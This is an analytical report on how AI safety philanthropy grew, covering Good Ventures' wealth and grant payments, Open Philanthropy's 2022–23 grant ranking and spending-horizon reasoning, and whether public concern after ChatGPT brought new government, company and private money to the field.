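Public estimates of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's wealth are unreliable. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote that public figures for the couple's net worth substantially understated the resources available, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied in November 2022 that Bloomberg's figure was fairly close, apart from about $3 billion in foundation assets, but that Forbes's was around half of Bloomberg's. Estimates can also move when the method changes. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work written largely by software, Bloomberg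 removed Moskovitz's Meta shares from its calculation in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed how many he owned. Its estimate fell by about $18 billion, although Moskovitz had not lost that money.

The tax returns avoid this problem, but they cover only part of the couple's wealth, and the table has only six years. Total assets and payments have a correlation of about 0.8, but any two series that both grow will be correlated. The year-to-year changes are more informative, and their correlation is about −0.9. Payments doubled in the year when assets fell, and they fell slightly in the year of the $1.91 billion gift. The correlation between changes in payments and changes in assets a year earlier is weakly positive, at about 0.3. With four or five pairs of years, none of these results can settle whether grants followed assets.

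Grants plausibly lagged assets by about a year. Many of the payments in the year to June 2022 must have been decided in 2021, after the foundation's investments had gained almost $1 billion and while Open Philanthropy was planning to double its giving. The fall in assets in 2022 would then have shown up the following year, when payments stopped growing.

Multi-year commitments lengthen the delay. By June 2023 the foundation had approved $135 million in grants for later payment, more than a third of what it paid out in the following year, although some may have been due after that. These grants included $36 million for the US Agency for International Development and about $24 million for RAND, a research institute that works on AI policy among many other subjects. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, received half of a $5.5 million grant in May 2022 and the other half in January 2023. The foundation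 had decided on the second payment the previous spring, so the crash in between did not stop it.

Grants could also rise while wealth fell because Open Philanthropy was still building up its giving in 2021. Its model suggested spending roughly 8% to 10% of remaining assets each year. Berger and Favaloro expected 2022 spending to be the highest ever, both in dollars and as a share of assets. Since grants rose by about 60% while assets nearly halved, that share must have roughly tripled. Falling wealth had lowered the amount Open Philanthropy could sensibly spend, but it was still spending less than that. A weak correlation between wealth and grants during the build-up does not show that wealth would stay unimportant afterward.

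### The recovery and the 2024 exits

Good Ventures' total assets almost doubled between June 2022 and June 2024, from $4.00 billion to $7.94 billion. Gifts to the foundation added about $2.7 billion and investments about $2.0 billion, while it spent about $0.8 billion. Its charitable payments in the year to June 2024 were only 10% higher than in the year to June 2022.

These payments cover all causes. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put Good Ventures' giving for international development at $203 million in 2024, equal to more than half of what the foundation paid out for all causes in the year to June. AI safety grants could therefore have grown considerably without changing the total much. The foundation's payments also fall well short of what Open Philanthropy recommends, partly because of timing and partly because some of the money comes from elsewhere. Still, most of any effect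 the recovery had on the foundation's payments had not appeared by mid-2024.

In June 2024, with its assets at their highest level yet, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes in the near term by default. The sub-causes included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It explained that adding so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that each one took up its leaders' time and energy.

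Moskovitz's comments at the time support the view that money was not the problem. He wrote that capital had started to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly treated everything else grantmaking requires the same way. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence among the resources scarcer than capital, and he thought AI safety deserved more of them. The exits may therefore have left the donors with more attention for the AI work they kept.

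They also closed off funding for some people who worked on AI risk. Habryka wrote that Lightcone could no longer receive Open Philanthropy grants, even though he considered Lightcone's effect on the field undeniably large. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on the moral status of AI again and to consider more right-of-center AI policy projects. A grant database would show some of this funding disappearing and then returning, but neither change is evidence about the donors' wealth, and neither was caused by revised AI timelines.

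### When AI makes the donors richer

From 2023 onward, success in AI could raise both donors' wealth and their concern about AI, two influences on funding that have so far appeared separate. A product like ChatGPT could convince donors that advanced AI was closer and also increase the value of their shares in companies that benefit from AI.

The foundation's own investments would have benefited. On 30 June 2023 it held $281 million of Microsoft, $278 million of the chip designer Nvidia, $226 million of the chip manufacturer TSMC, $193 million of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and $135 million of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. These five holdings, and those in ten companies that make chips, chip design software or networking equipment, made up almost 60% of its $2.41 billion in company shares and about a quarter of all its assets.

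The foundation held about 40 times as much Nvidia as Apple, whereas an ordinary index fund would have held more Apple, which was then by far the more valuable company. The heavy investment in AI and computer chips was therefore probably deliberate. In the following year, when Nvidia's share price nearly tripled, the foundation's investments gained about $1.7 billion, or 30% of its net assets at the start of the year. The annual figures do not show how much of this came from AI shares, but the size and timing of the gain are consistent with a large contribution from them.

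The tilt toward AI also makes it unclear whether wealth was a confounder or a mediator, because the tax return doesn't explain why these investments were chosen. If the people who chose them did so because they had read Open Philanthropy's forecasts, some of the foundation's gains would be an effect of the reports, and wealth would be a mediator. If they were following the market or had reached their own conclusions about AI, wealth would be a confounder.

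Moskovitz also has a personal stake in Anthropic of uncertain size. Longterm Wiki lists him as an investor in the company's first two funding rounds and reports that he moved $500 million of his stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. That is more than the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. The wiki also estimates that he owned between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic, but that estimate is much weaker evidence because the wiki gives no primary source for it.

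Even a 0.1% stake in Anthropic would have been worth nearly $1 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026. That is more than all the gifts Good Ventures received in the year to June 2024. The shares may be hard to sell, and Moskovitz may not plan to spend the proceeds on AI safety. But a donor who expects to become much richer can give more before selling anything.

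Other potential donors are in the same position as Moskovitz. Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Many of the company's employees also plan to donate shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* One interviewee argued that recipients would not face clawbacks like those after the FTX collapse, even if the whole AI industry failed, because the employees had earned their shares legitimately. A crash in AI shares would still reduce future donations.

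It is hard to separate the effect of donors' wealth from the effect of their concern about AI in 2025 and 2026, when AI safety funding grew fastest. AI was advancing quickly, and AI companies were becoming far more valuable. Subtracting an estimate for wealth would not isolate the effect of growing concern, because the same advances in AI were behind much of the increase in both.

The two influences moved in opposite directions only in 2022. That year, Cotra's forecast moved ten years closer and Open Philanthropy's available assets nearly halved, but longtermist grantmaking still grew. Rising wealth cannot explain that growth, except through plans that Open Philanthropy had made in 2021. Cotra's update could have influenced grants made before August only if staff already knew its conclusions. A simpler possible cause is that Open Philanthropy was finding more longtermist projects it considered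 worth funding.

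## How did Open Philanthropy reset its funding bar in the winter of 2022–23?

In November 2022, with its assets sharply down and the Future Fund collapsing, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants until it had worked out which ones it could still afford. Over the next weeks, its staff ranked their past grants and used the ranking to set a higher funding bar, which was still in force in 2024. Karnofsky described the procedure publicly, so readers can look for where a forecast about AI could have changed the result.

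### The pause

The pause covered the whole longtermist portfolio, and Karnofsky gave three reasons for it. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy would have to choose among many more projects. Its capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, though he said Meta was a smaller part of the donors' portfolio than some people assumed. And the longtermist community was growing, so the number of good applications would keep rising whatever happened to FTX or the stock market.

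Staff kept making some small or urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar, and Open Philanthropy honored its existing commitments. It kept its open calls running but mostly put off evaluating the applications. Some grants that staff would have approved in the last weeks of 2022 must therefore have been delayed until 2023, which makes the 2022 total look a little low and the 2023 total a little high.

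Karnofsky (2023) wrote at the end of January, in *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, that the pause had ended about a month earlier. So staff settled the new bar within about a month of ChatGPT's release and before Davidson's takeoff draft appeared, though Cotra's two-year update had been public since August.

### Ranking eighteen months of grants

Each team lead ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged these lists into one, mostly deferring to the team leads. The exercise also included some grants by the FTX-associated funders. The rankers relied on rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions. They were told to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two.

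Taken literally, that instruction favors big grants. A $5 million grant can rank above a $50,000 grant because it has more total impact, even if the smaller one has more impact per dollar. Karnofsky at first defended this, then decided that impact per dollar was the better test. He suspected that most rankers had been using it anyway.

Staff split some grants into slices, called *tranches*, and ranked each one separately, because a project's second $1 million often does much less good than its first. A higher bar could therefore shrink a grant without eliminating it, as in the bednet example.

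With the finished list, staff could see which past grants would have fit within any total budget. They grouped the grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. After considering a few possibilities, they agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition," on the following rule.

| Tier | New guidance | Share of past longtermist dollars |
|---|---|---|
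| 1 to 4 | Fund | about 40% |
| 5 | Fund if the grant takes little time to investigate and does not imply long-term support | about 30% |
| Below 5 | Decline | about 30% |

Between 40% and 70% of Open Philanthropy's past spending would therefore have met the new bar, and Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate. He added that the other 45% had not been bad grants, but that the bar was now much higher.

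These percentages are shares of the money granted. A reader who commented on Karnofsky's post counted 142 longtermist grants in the public database from July 2021 to the end of 2022, worth about $235 million, of which the ten largest made up $129 million. By that count, grants worth between $94 million and $165 million would have met the new bar, and moving one or two of the largest grants up or down a tier would have changed the percentage noticeably.

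Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, shows what the change meant for a single grant. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the building as a venue for workshops and conferences while FTX was making huge commitments. According to Berger, those commitments made resources look more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. After the collapse the purchase no longer qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures, which owned the building, to sell it. Berger did not think that a grant falling below the new bar was in itself a sign of error. In his view, a funder that has no such grants when expected funding halves was previously spending too cautiously. (He did regret the grant for the damage it did to other people's reputations.)

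Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. Several heads of organizations, including Habryka, offered to have theirs made public, while other commenters worried that readers would treat a rating of one grant as a rating of the whole organization. Without the tiers, outsiders cannot check whether AI grants did better than biosecurity grants under the new bar. That comparison would have been some of the best evidence on whether shorter AI timelines had changed the staff's judgments.

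### Why a higher bar did not mean less spending

Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years, even though only about 55% of past spending would have passed the new test. That figure describes old grants and doesn't determine how much Open Philanthropy would spend on new ones.

In a hypothetical example, a funder gave $100 million last year, and $55 million of that would pass the new bar. If the same projects apply again, spending drops to $55 million. But if the set of projects above the bar grows by 50% a year, spending reaches about $83 million after one year and $124 million after two, returning to its old level in about a year and a half. The 50% is Berger's 2024 estimate of how fast opportunities above the bar had been growing over the previous few years, though he saw early signs of a slowdown. Former Future Fund grantees looking for a new funder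 would speed up the recovery further.

Open Philanthropy's spending was roughly flat in 2023, as Karnofsky had said it might be. Because the bar and the pool of applicants had both changed, the flat total is compatible with Open Philanthropy caring more about AI risk, the same amount or somewhat less. Accounts from rejected grantees are no better as evidence of how much it cared. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual, and many applicants would have faced a higher bar even if total spending had not changed.

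### How long should the money last?

To choose among the tiers, staff needed some idea of a sustainable budget. They asked how much they could spend each year if the capital available for longtermist work were to run out in 20 to 50 years.

Suppose a donor starts with capital *K*, earns a return *r* each year after inflation, and spends the same amount *S* at the end of every year. After one year the donor has *K*(1 + *r*) − *S*. After two years the donor has *K*(1 + *r*)^2 − *S*(1 + *r*) − *S*, because the first year's spending also loses a year of returns. After *n* years the balance is

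*K*(1 + *r*)^*n* − *S* × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) / *r*

Setting this to zero and solving for the share of the original capital spent each year gives

*S* / *K* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

With a return of 5%, the spending rate is about 8% a year over 20 years and about 5.5% over 50 years. Karnofsky gave these two figures and described the difference between them as not huge. As the horizon lengthens, the rate falls toward 5%, the rate at which the donor spends only the returns and the money lasts forever. Shortening the horizon below 20 years changes the rate much more, raising it to about 13% over 10 years and 23% over 5.

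Suppose, for illustration, that Open Philanthropy had responded to the forecasting reports by planning for 10 years instead of 20, just as its capital fell by 40%, the drop it reported for the first half of 2022. The next table gives the yearly budget as a percentage of the capital before the fall.

| Horizon | No loss | 25% loss | 40% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
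| 20 years | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 13.0% | 9.7% | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The budget would have gone from 8.0% of the original capital to 7.8%. Someone looking only at the yearly totals would see almost no change and might conclude that the reports had no effect. But with the same loss and no reports, the budget would have been 4.8%, so in this example the reports raised spending by more than 60%.

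The asset fall probably hid less in early 2023 than the table implies, because Open Philanthropy was spending well below its ceiling. Karnofsky wrote that, under the new policy, spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. That puts the actual rate at about 4%, which is below the assumed return, so the capital would have kept growing. A shorter horizon could still have mattered by raising the ceiling, because staff deliberately left room for good opportunities to multiply, and a higher ceiling would have made it easier to fund all of tier 5 at once.

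The same remark allows a rough estimate of the sums. The reader's $235 million over 18 months is about $157 million a year. If that was the rate of longtermist spending, then twice that rate is 8% of about $3.9 billion. The ceiling would be about $310 million a year with a 20-year horizon and about $510 million a year with a 10-year horizon. Any grants missing from the database would raise all these figures.

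### Where could a forecast have entered?

Karnofsky's post did not connect its 20-to-50-year spending horizon with AI timelines, though the horizon is the most obvious place for a connection. Cotra's update gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2040, before a 20-year plan made in early 2023 would have ended. Karnofsky said he hoped other funders would have arrived by the time the money was gone.

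One reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not plan to spend at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years, and said it had published no change in its spending plans even after Cotra discussed her shorter timelines. Another thought that a slow stream of funding for 50 years of alignment research made no sense if AGI would arrive within 20 years.

Karnofsky, in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, answered that spending down faster would not obviously be right even if the median forecast were well under 20 years. He wanted to hold capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what to fund. He also thought that even a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines was some reason to keep money back for that case. Tristan Cook agreed that his models of optimal spending also allowed for a late period in which a funder spends a large part of what remains.

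Karnofsky accepted that faster spending could be justified if the extra grants allowed by a lower bar were good enough, but after looking down the ranked list, he didn't think they were. The people who wanted faster spending mostly based their case on when AGI would arrive, which doesn't settle how good those grants would be today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly distinguishes the probability of a scenario from how much difference a given strategy would make if it came true. A donor can believe that AI will probably arrive soon and still conclude that money does more good in the less likely, slower case.

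A funder can therefore accept a forecast in full without changing its budget. Karnofsky's reply shows that he had considered shorter timelines and had reasons not to base the horizon on them. This is fairly direct evidence that the reports did not raise longtermist spending in this way in early 2023.

Beliefs about AI could also have affected the bar through the share of money assumed for longtermist work. Staff planned on 30% to 50% of all the funding available to Open Philanthropy. Moving from 30% to 50% raises the budget by two thirds, about as much as cutting the horizon from 20 years to slightly under 10. A donor who came to believe that AI might transform the world by 2040 would have a reason to choose 50% or more. In his post, Karnofsky called the range conservative and said the share might end up above 50%, but he left the decision to a separate review of how to divide money between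 causes. He did not cite an AI forecast there as a reason for the range.

Finally, forecasts could have influenced the ranking. If AI is 30 years away, a program that introduces undergraduates to the field may be among the best grants on the list. If it is eight years away, a team that can publish useful research next year looks better. Since all three longtermist areas ended up in one list, shorter timelines could also have lifted AI grants above biosecurity grants. Karnofsky said little about how the rankers weighed these considerations. He noted that a ranking can depend on opinions about how good future opportunities will be, but doubted that differences in those opinions had mattered much.

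### A bar without a number

In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate every grant's value per dollar, as in Berger and Favaloro's idealized method, perhaps by how much the grant reduced the probability of an existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try it, but no attempt had produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to depart from his informal judgment. He thought that doing it well enough to change decisions would take far more time than anyone had yet spent, and that the time was better used finding and evaluating grants.

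When a reader asked whether the marginal grant now had to be two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky had no answer. Staff had chosen to rank grants, largely because they could not credibly estimate how much better one was than another. The bar for global health, by contrast, was a number, and people could say by what factor it had risen.

His remark was about estimates of what grants achieve, not forecasts of when AI will arrive, but it rules out one way those forecasts could have affected the ranking. A formal model would take the probability of transformative AI by a given year as an input, so moving the median from 2050 to 2040 would change every AI grant's score by a traceable amount. Because the ranking was ordinal and made partly by intuition, the forecasts could have influenced it only through a team lead's judgment when comparing two grants, and any such influence left no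 record.

### Dividing the money between causes

In the winter exercise, Open Philanthropy set the bar within its longtermist portfolio but left the portfolio's size provisional. It had decided in the fall of 2022 to reconsider how it split its money, which until then had gone about 70% to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work. It hoped to have a new "house view" on the split by the end of 2023.

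The first published consequence was a cut in funding for GiveWell's recommendations. In October 2023 Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who then ran the global health side, committed $300 million over three years. That was $100 million a year, the same as in 2020 and down from $350 million in 2022. They had also raised the global health bar from 1,100–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x, which means preventing the loss of a year of healthy life for about $50. They listed several causes, including assets still about a third below their level at the end of 2021, better grants in newer global health programs, and more opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. They also cited unspecified "events in the world" as a reason for revisiting the split.

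Berger reported the outcome of the whole review in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks and aim to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that cleared the bar. It had not decided whether to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere if the supply of such grants stopped growing.

Open Philanthropy used a rule of thumb about diminishing returns to account for the FTX collapse. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the value of a field's funding grows with the logarithm of the total. If *F* is the total and *a* measures how important the field is, the value is *a* × ln *F*, and the value of the next dollar is *a* / *F*. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars. Losing the fund cut expected funding for the field by more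 than half, which, by this formula, more than doubled the value of the next dollar.

Forecasts of AI would change *a*. A funder who comes to think that AI risk matters twice as much will value the next dollar twice as highly, just as if half the field's money had vanished. Either change would lead the funder to spend more, so one cannot tell from that decision alone which change caused it. Berger cited both kinds of reason, since rapid progress in AI had also raised his view of the stakes, but he quantified only the loss of FTX.

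The question of the spending horizon came back a year later, in March 2025, when Berger wrote that timelines to transformative AI had seemingly shortened and that a central open question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. He said the answer depended partly on whether there were enough good opportunities to absorb the money, the test Karnofsky had applied in 2023. By then the donors had less room to increase spending within a given horizon. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a center for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had been approaching a spend-down rate in recent years. Once spending is near that rate, a shorter horizon allows a larger budget immediately, which was not the case when Open Philanthropy was spending half of what a 20-year plan allowed.

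The cut to global health was partly temporary. Klemin (2026), in *Monthly Newsletter*, announced that Coefficient Giving had renewed and increased its support for GiveWell, with $175 million more for 2026. Coefficient Giving later wrote in its annual letter that nearly all of its funds had bigger budgets in 2026, although it still faced some zero-sum choices between causes. In the middle of the year, it made a much larger pledge to GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

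Berger had promised to revisit the split before the end of 2026, but it had already shifted a long way. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year. It expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. The two areas would then make up more than half of the total, compared with 30% historically and roughly 40% in 2025. The comparison is loose because large multi-year commitments inflate the 2026 figure for AI. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a little over half of the increase in AI and biosecurity funding since 2025 would have happened with the split unchanged, because the total doubled. The rest came from the two areas' larger share, which by then exceeded the top of the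 range Karnofsky had planned for.

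## Did the public reaction to ChatGPT bring more money to AI safety?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during Open Philanthropy's pause on new longtermist grants. Within nine months, many more people were worried about AI. Their concern could have increased safety funding if governments or AI companies started paying for safety work, new private donors appeared, or existing donors gave more.

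### How far opinion moved

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
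| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew changed the question's wording slightly after 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining them. Only the surveys from December 2022 onward are strictly comparable with each other, and ChatGPT had already been out for about two weeks by then. But concern in December 2022 was only one point higher than in 2021, so the release had probably not changed many minds yet.

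Concern then rose 14 points in under eight months. Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December (*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*) and 11,201 the following summer, samples too large for chance to explain the rise.

Growing awareness of AI also can't explain the rise in concern on its own. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned in both surveys, so if people had simply moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted that group's opinions, overall concern would have fallen slightly.

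Nervousness about AI also rose outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Views on AI 2023* (2023) found that 52% of respondents across 31 countries were nervous about products that use AI. In the 24 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in December 2021, nervousness had risen by an average of 12 points.

These polls measure something much broader than fear of a catastrophe. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, told TechNewsWorld that people who answered Pew's question in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies." Many respondents also have everyday harms in mind. In 2023, 53% of Americans told Pew that AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who worries mainly about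 privacy or work has no particular reason to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

### The letter and the statement

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 dealt with the dangers that AI safety donors care about. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research." The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, according to a copy the institute made that day, which was about 87% of the 31,810 it later reached.

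On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Center for AI Safety, 2023, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). The release also cites a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That question is much closer to donors' concerns than Pew's, but the release gives no earlier figure for comparison.

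AI safety donors had helped build both organizations. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for AI Safety had received grants from Open Philanthropy and at least $6.5 million from FTX. Earlier AI safety funding therefore partly caused the public reaction.

The forecasting reports may also have contributed a little. The open letter cites a 2022 report that Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but it cites none of the six forecasting reports. It cites two papers about GPT-4 to support its statement that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. People who signed the letter were reacting to a model they could try for themselves.

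### Government and company money

Four new sources of funding date from 2023.

| Source | When | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | Announced April 2023 | £100M | British government |
| US National Science Foundation program | 2023 and 2024 | $20M | The foundation, with $5M from Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Fund | Announced October 2023 | Over $10M | Four AI companies and several philanthropists |
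| Superalignment Fast Grants | Announced December 2023 | $10M | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |

The British government promised by far the most money, and ChatGPT clearly influenced the decision. Its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* uses ChatGPT and Google's Bard to explain what foundation models are. It is less clear that the money was for safety. The government planned to spend it on infrastructure and public service procurement, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities. It expected the first pilots in public services within six months and predicted faster productivity growth. But Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that the taskforce would prioritize safety and reliability.

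By June the emphasis had shifted toward safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research." The extinction statement came out between the two announcements and may have influenced ministers, though they may also have been adding detail to an existing plan.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later in 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The responsible government department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. That is roughly $80 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 or 2024 by the narrower count ($46 million and $63.6 million). The philanthropic totals exclude this money. DSIT describes the later years' funding as enough to maintain current operations,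 so Britain's contribution, like public concern, rose after ChatGPT and then leveled off.

The companies gave far less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to pay for independent research. Tallinn, Schmidt (the former head of Google) and two foundations also contributed, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about a thousand times the size of the fund.

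OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and fellowships to graduate students. OpenAI was looking for people who had never worked on alignment, so the program could have drawn new researchers into the field even where it added little money. According to a comment under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the program's $10 million came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization.

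ChatGPT's effect is harder to judge for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. A quarter of the money for its AI safety program came from Open Philanthropy, which already funded AI safety. Government agencies also usually need many months to design a research program, so some of the planning may have preceded ChatGPT.

The three American programs probably gave out about $23 million in 2024, roughly a fifth of that year's $111 million in AI safety grants in the narrower count. This was real growth for a small field. Companies were also paying for their own safety teams, which cost perhaps $32 million a year across four companies in 2023, if each researcher cost about twice their salary. But Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025 alone, so the three programs are too small to explain the field's growth after 2024.

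### Did new donors appear?

Many people expected the public reaction to ChatGPT to bring more money to AI safety. In the autumn of 2023, traders on a small prediction market gave a 45% chance that a new donor would give at least $50 million to longtermist causes before the end of 2024 and be expected to keep giving that much each year. Longview Philanthropy had noticed more interest in AI safety among the wealthy people it advises and others, and knew of perhaps $20 million to $100 million in extra donations for 2024. The narrower count for 2024 includes no new private donor on that scale, but it leaves out money that Longview directed.

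New grantmaking organizations appeared in 2023, largely with familiar backers. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, including $5 million from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn mainly funded. Lightspeed drew about 600 applications. Attention seems to have increased the number of people asking for AI safety money faster than the number of people giving it. A new fund again drew on familiar backers in 2026, when Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which planned to give about $20 million in its first round, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others.

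Most of the large funders of 2026 also predate ChatGPT. Longview began in 2018, and SFF and Macroscopic began in 2019. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is the main exception. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and ChatGPT's commercial success made that stake very valuable. The foundation's AI safety money therefore resulted from ChatGPT's success with customers and investors, and did not depend on anyone becoming more afraid of AI.

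However, we can't tell from an organization's age when its donors became interested. Longview mostly directs other people's money, and its total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, so it directed about twice as much in six months as in all its previous years. Some of that may have come from donors convinced by ChatGPT or its successors, but Longview's totals don't separate new donors from old ones. Even if new donors supplied all of the $200 million that Manifund expected Longview to give in 2026, they would account for about a tenth of the field's expected funding that year.

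The clearest example of new money is a smaller one, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has raised about $30 million from several donors over three years. Anthropic's founders and employees may eventually give much more. The founders became rich recently, but they were already worried about AI safety before ChatGPT, when they started a company focused on it in 2021.

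### What existing donors could learn from ChatGPT

The remaining question is whether ChatGPT changed the minds of existing AI safety donors, which depends on how much they learned from it.

The effect of new evidence on a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true. Suppose two people each think there is a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within 15 years, which is odds of 1 to 9. One of them has never used a language model. To this person, a chatbot as good as ChatGPT seems five times as likely to appear in 2022 if transformative AI is close than if it is far away. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 36%. The other has spent a year using earlier models, and already knew that such a chatbot was possible. It would have appeared at about the same time either way, so this person's estimate stays at 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

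Open Philanthropy's AI staff were following AI progress closely before ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from a series it had already offered to software developers. In August 2022, almost four months before the release, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years closer in response to technical progress that most of the public had not yet noticed.

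But even someone who learned nothing new about AI's abilities may have learned how much money would go into it. In Cotra's biological anchors model, bigger AI development budgets bring the forecast date forward. A product that attracts tens of millions of users and a $10 billion investment raises those budgets. ChatGPT's popularity, which earlier language models had not shown, could therefore have shortened a careful forecaster's timeline.

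GPT-4 complicates the comparison because it was a large technical advance that was released while public attention was rising fastest. A donor who became more worried in the spring of 2023 may have been reacting to the model, to the open letter, or to both.

Insiders could also learn from the public reaction that governments were more likely to regulate AI. During 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the US Senate held a series of forums on AI, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. A grant to develop rules for AI companies is more useful when legislators are about to write such rules. By July 2023 Tallinn was giving priority to AI governance, and SFF's AI safety grants rose from about $7 million in 2022 to about $30 million in 2023. He had worried about AI long before ChatGPT, so the change is more plausibly due to a better chance of influencing governments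 than to a new belief about the danger. His pledge, which rose and fell with the price of ether, may explain part of the increase.

### Did funding follow attention?

ChatGPT could hardly have affected Open Philanthropy's totals for 2022, because the funder's pause covered most of December and grants take months to investigate. If public attention mattered to its budget, the effect should have appeared from mid-2023.

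| Year | Americans more concerned than excited | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38%, almost unchanged from 2021 | Longtermist grantmaking grew |
| 2023 | 52% | GCR spending roughly flat |
| 2024 | 51% | $168M for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | 50% | $351M |
| 2026 | 52% | Over $1B expected |

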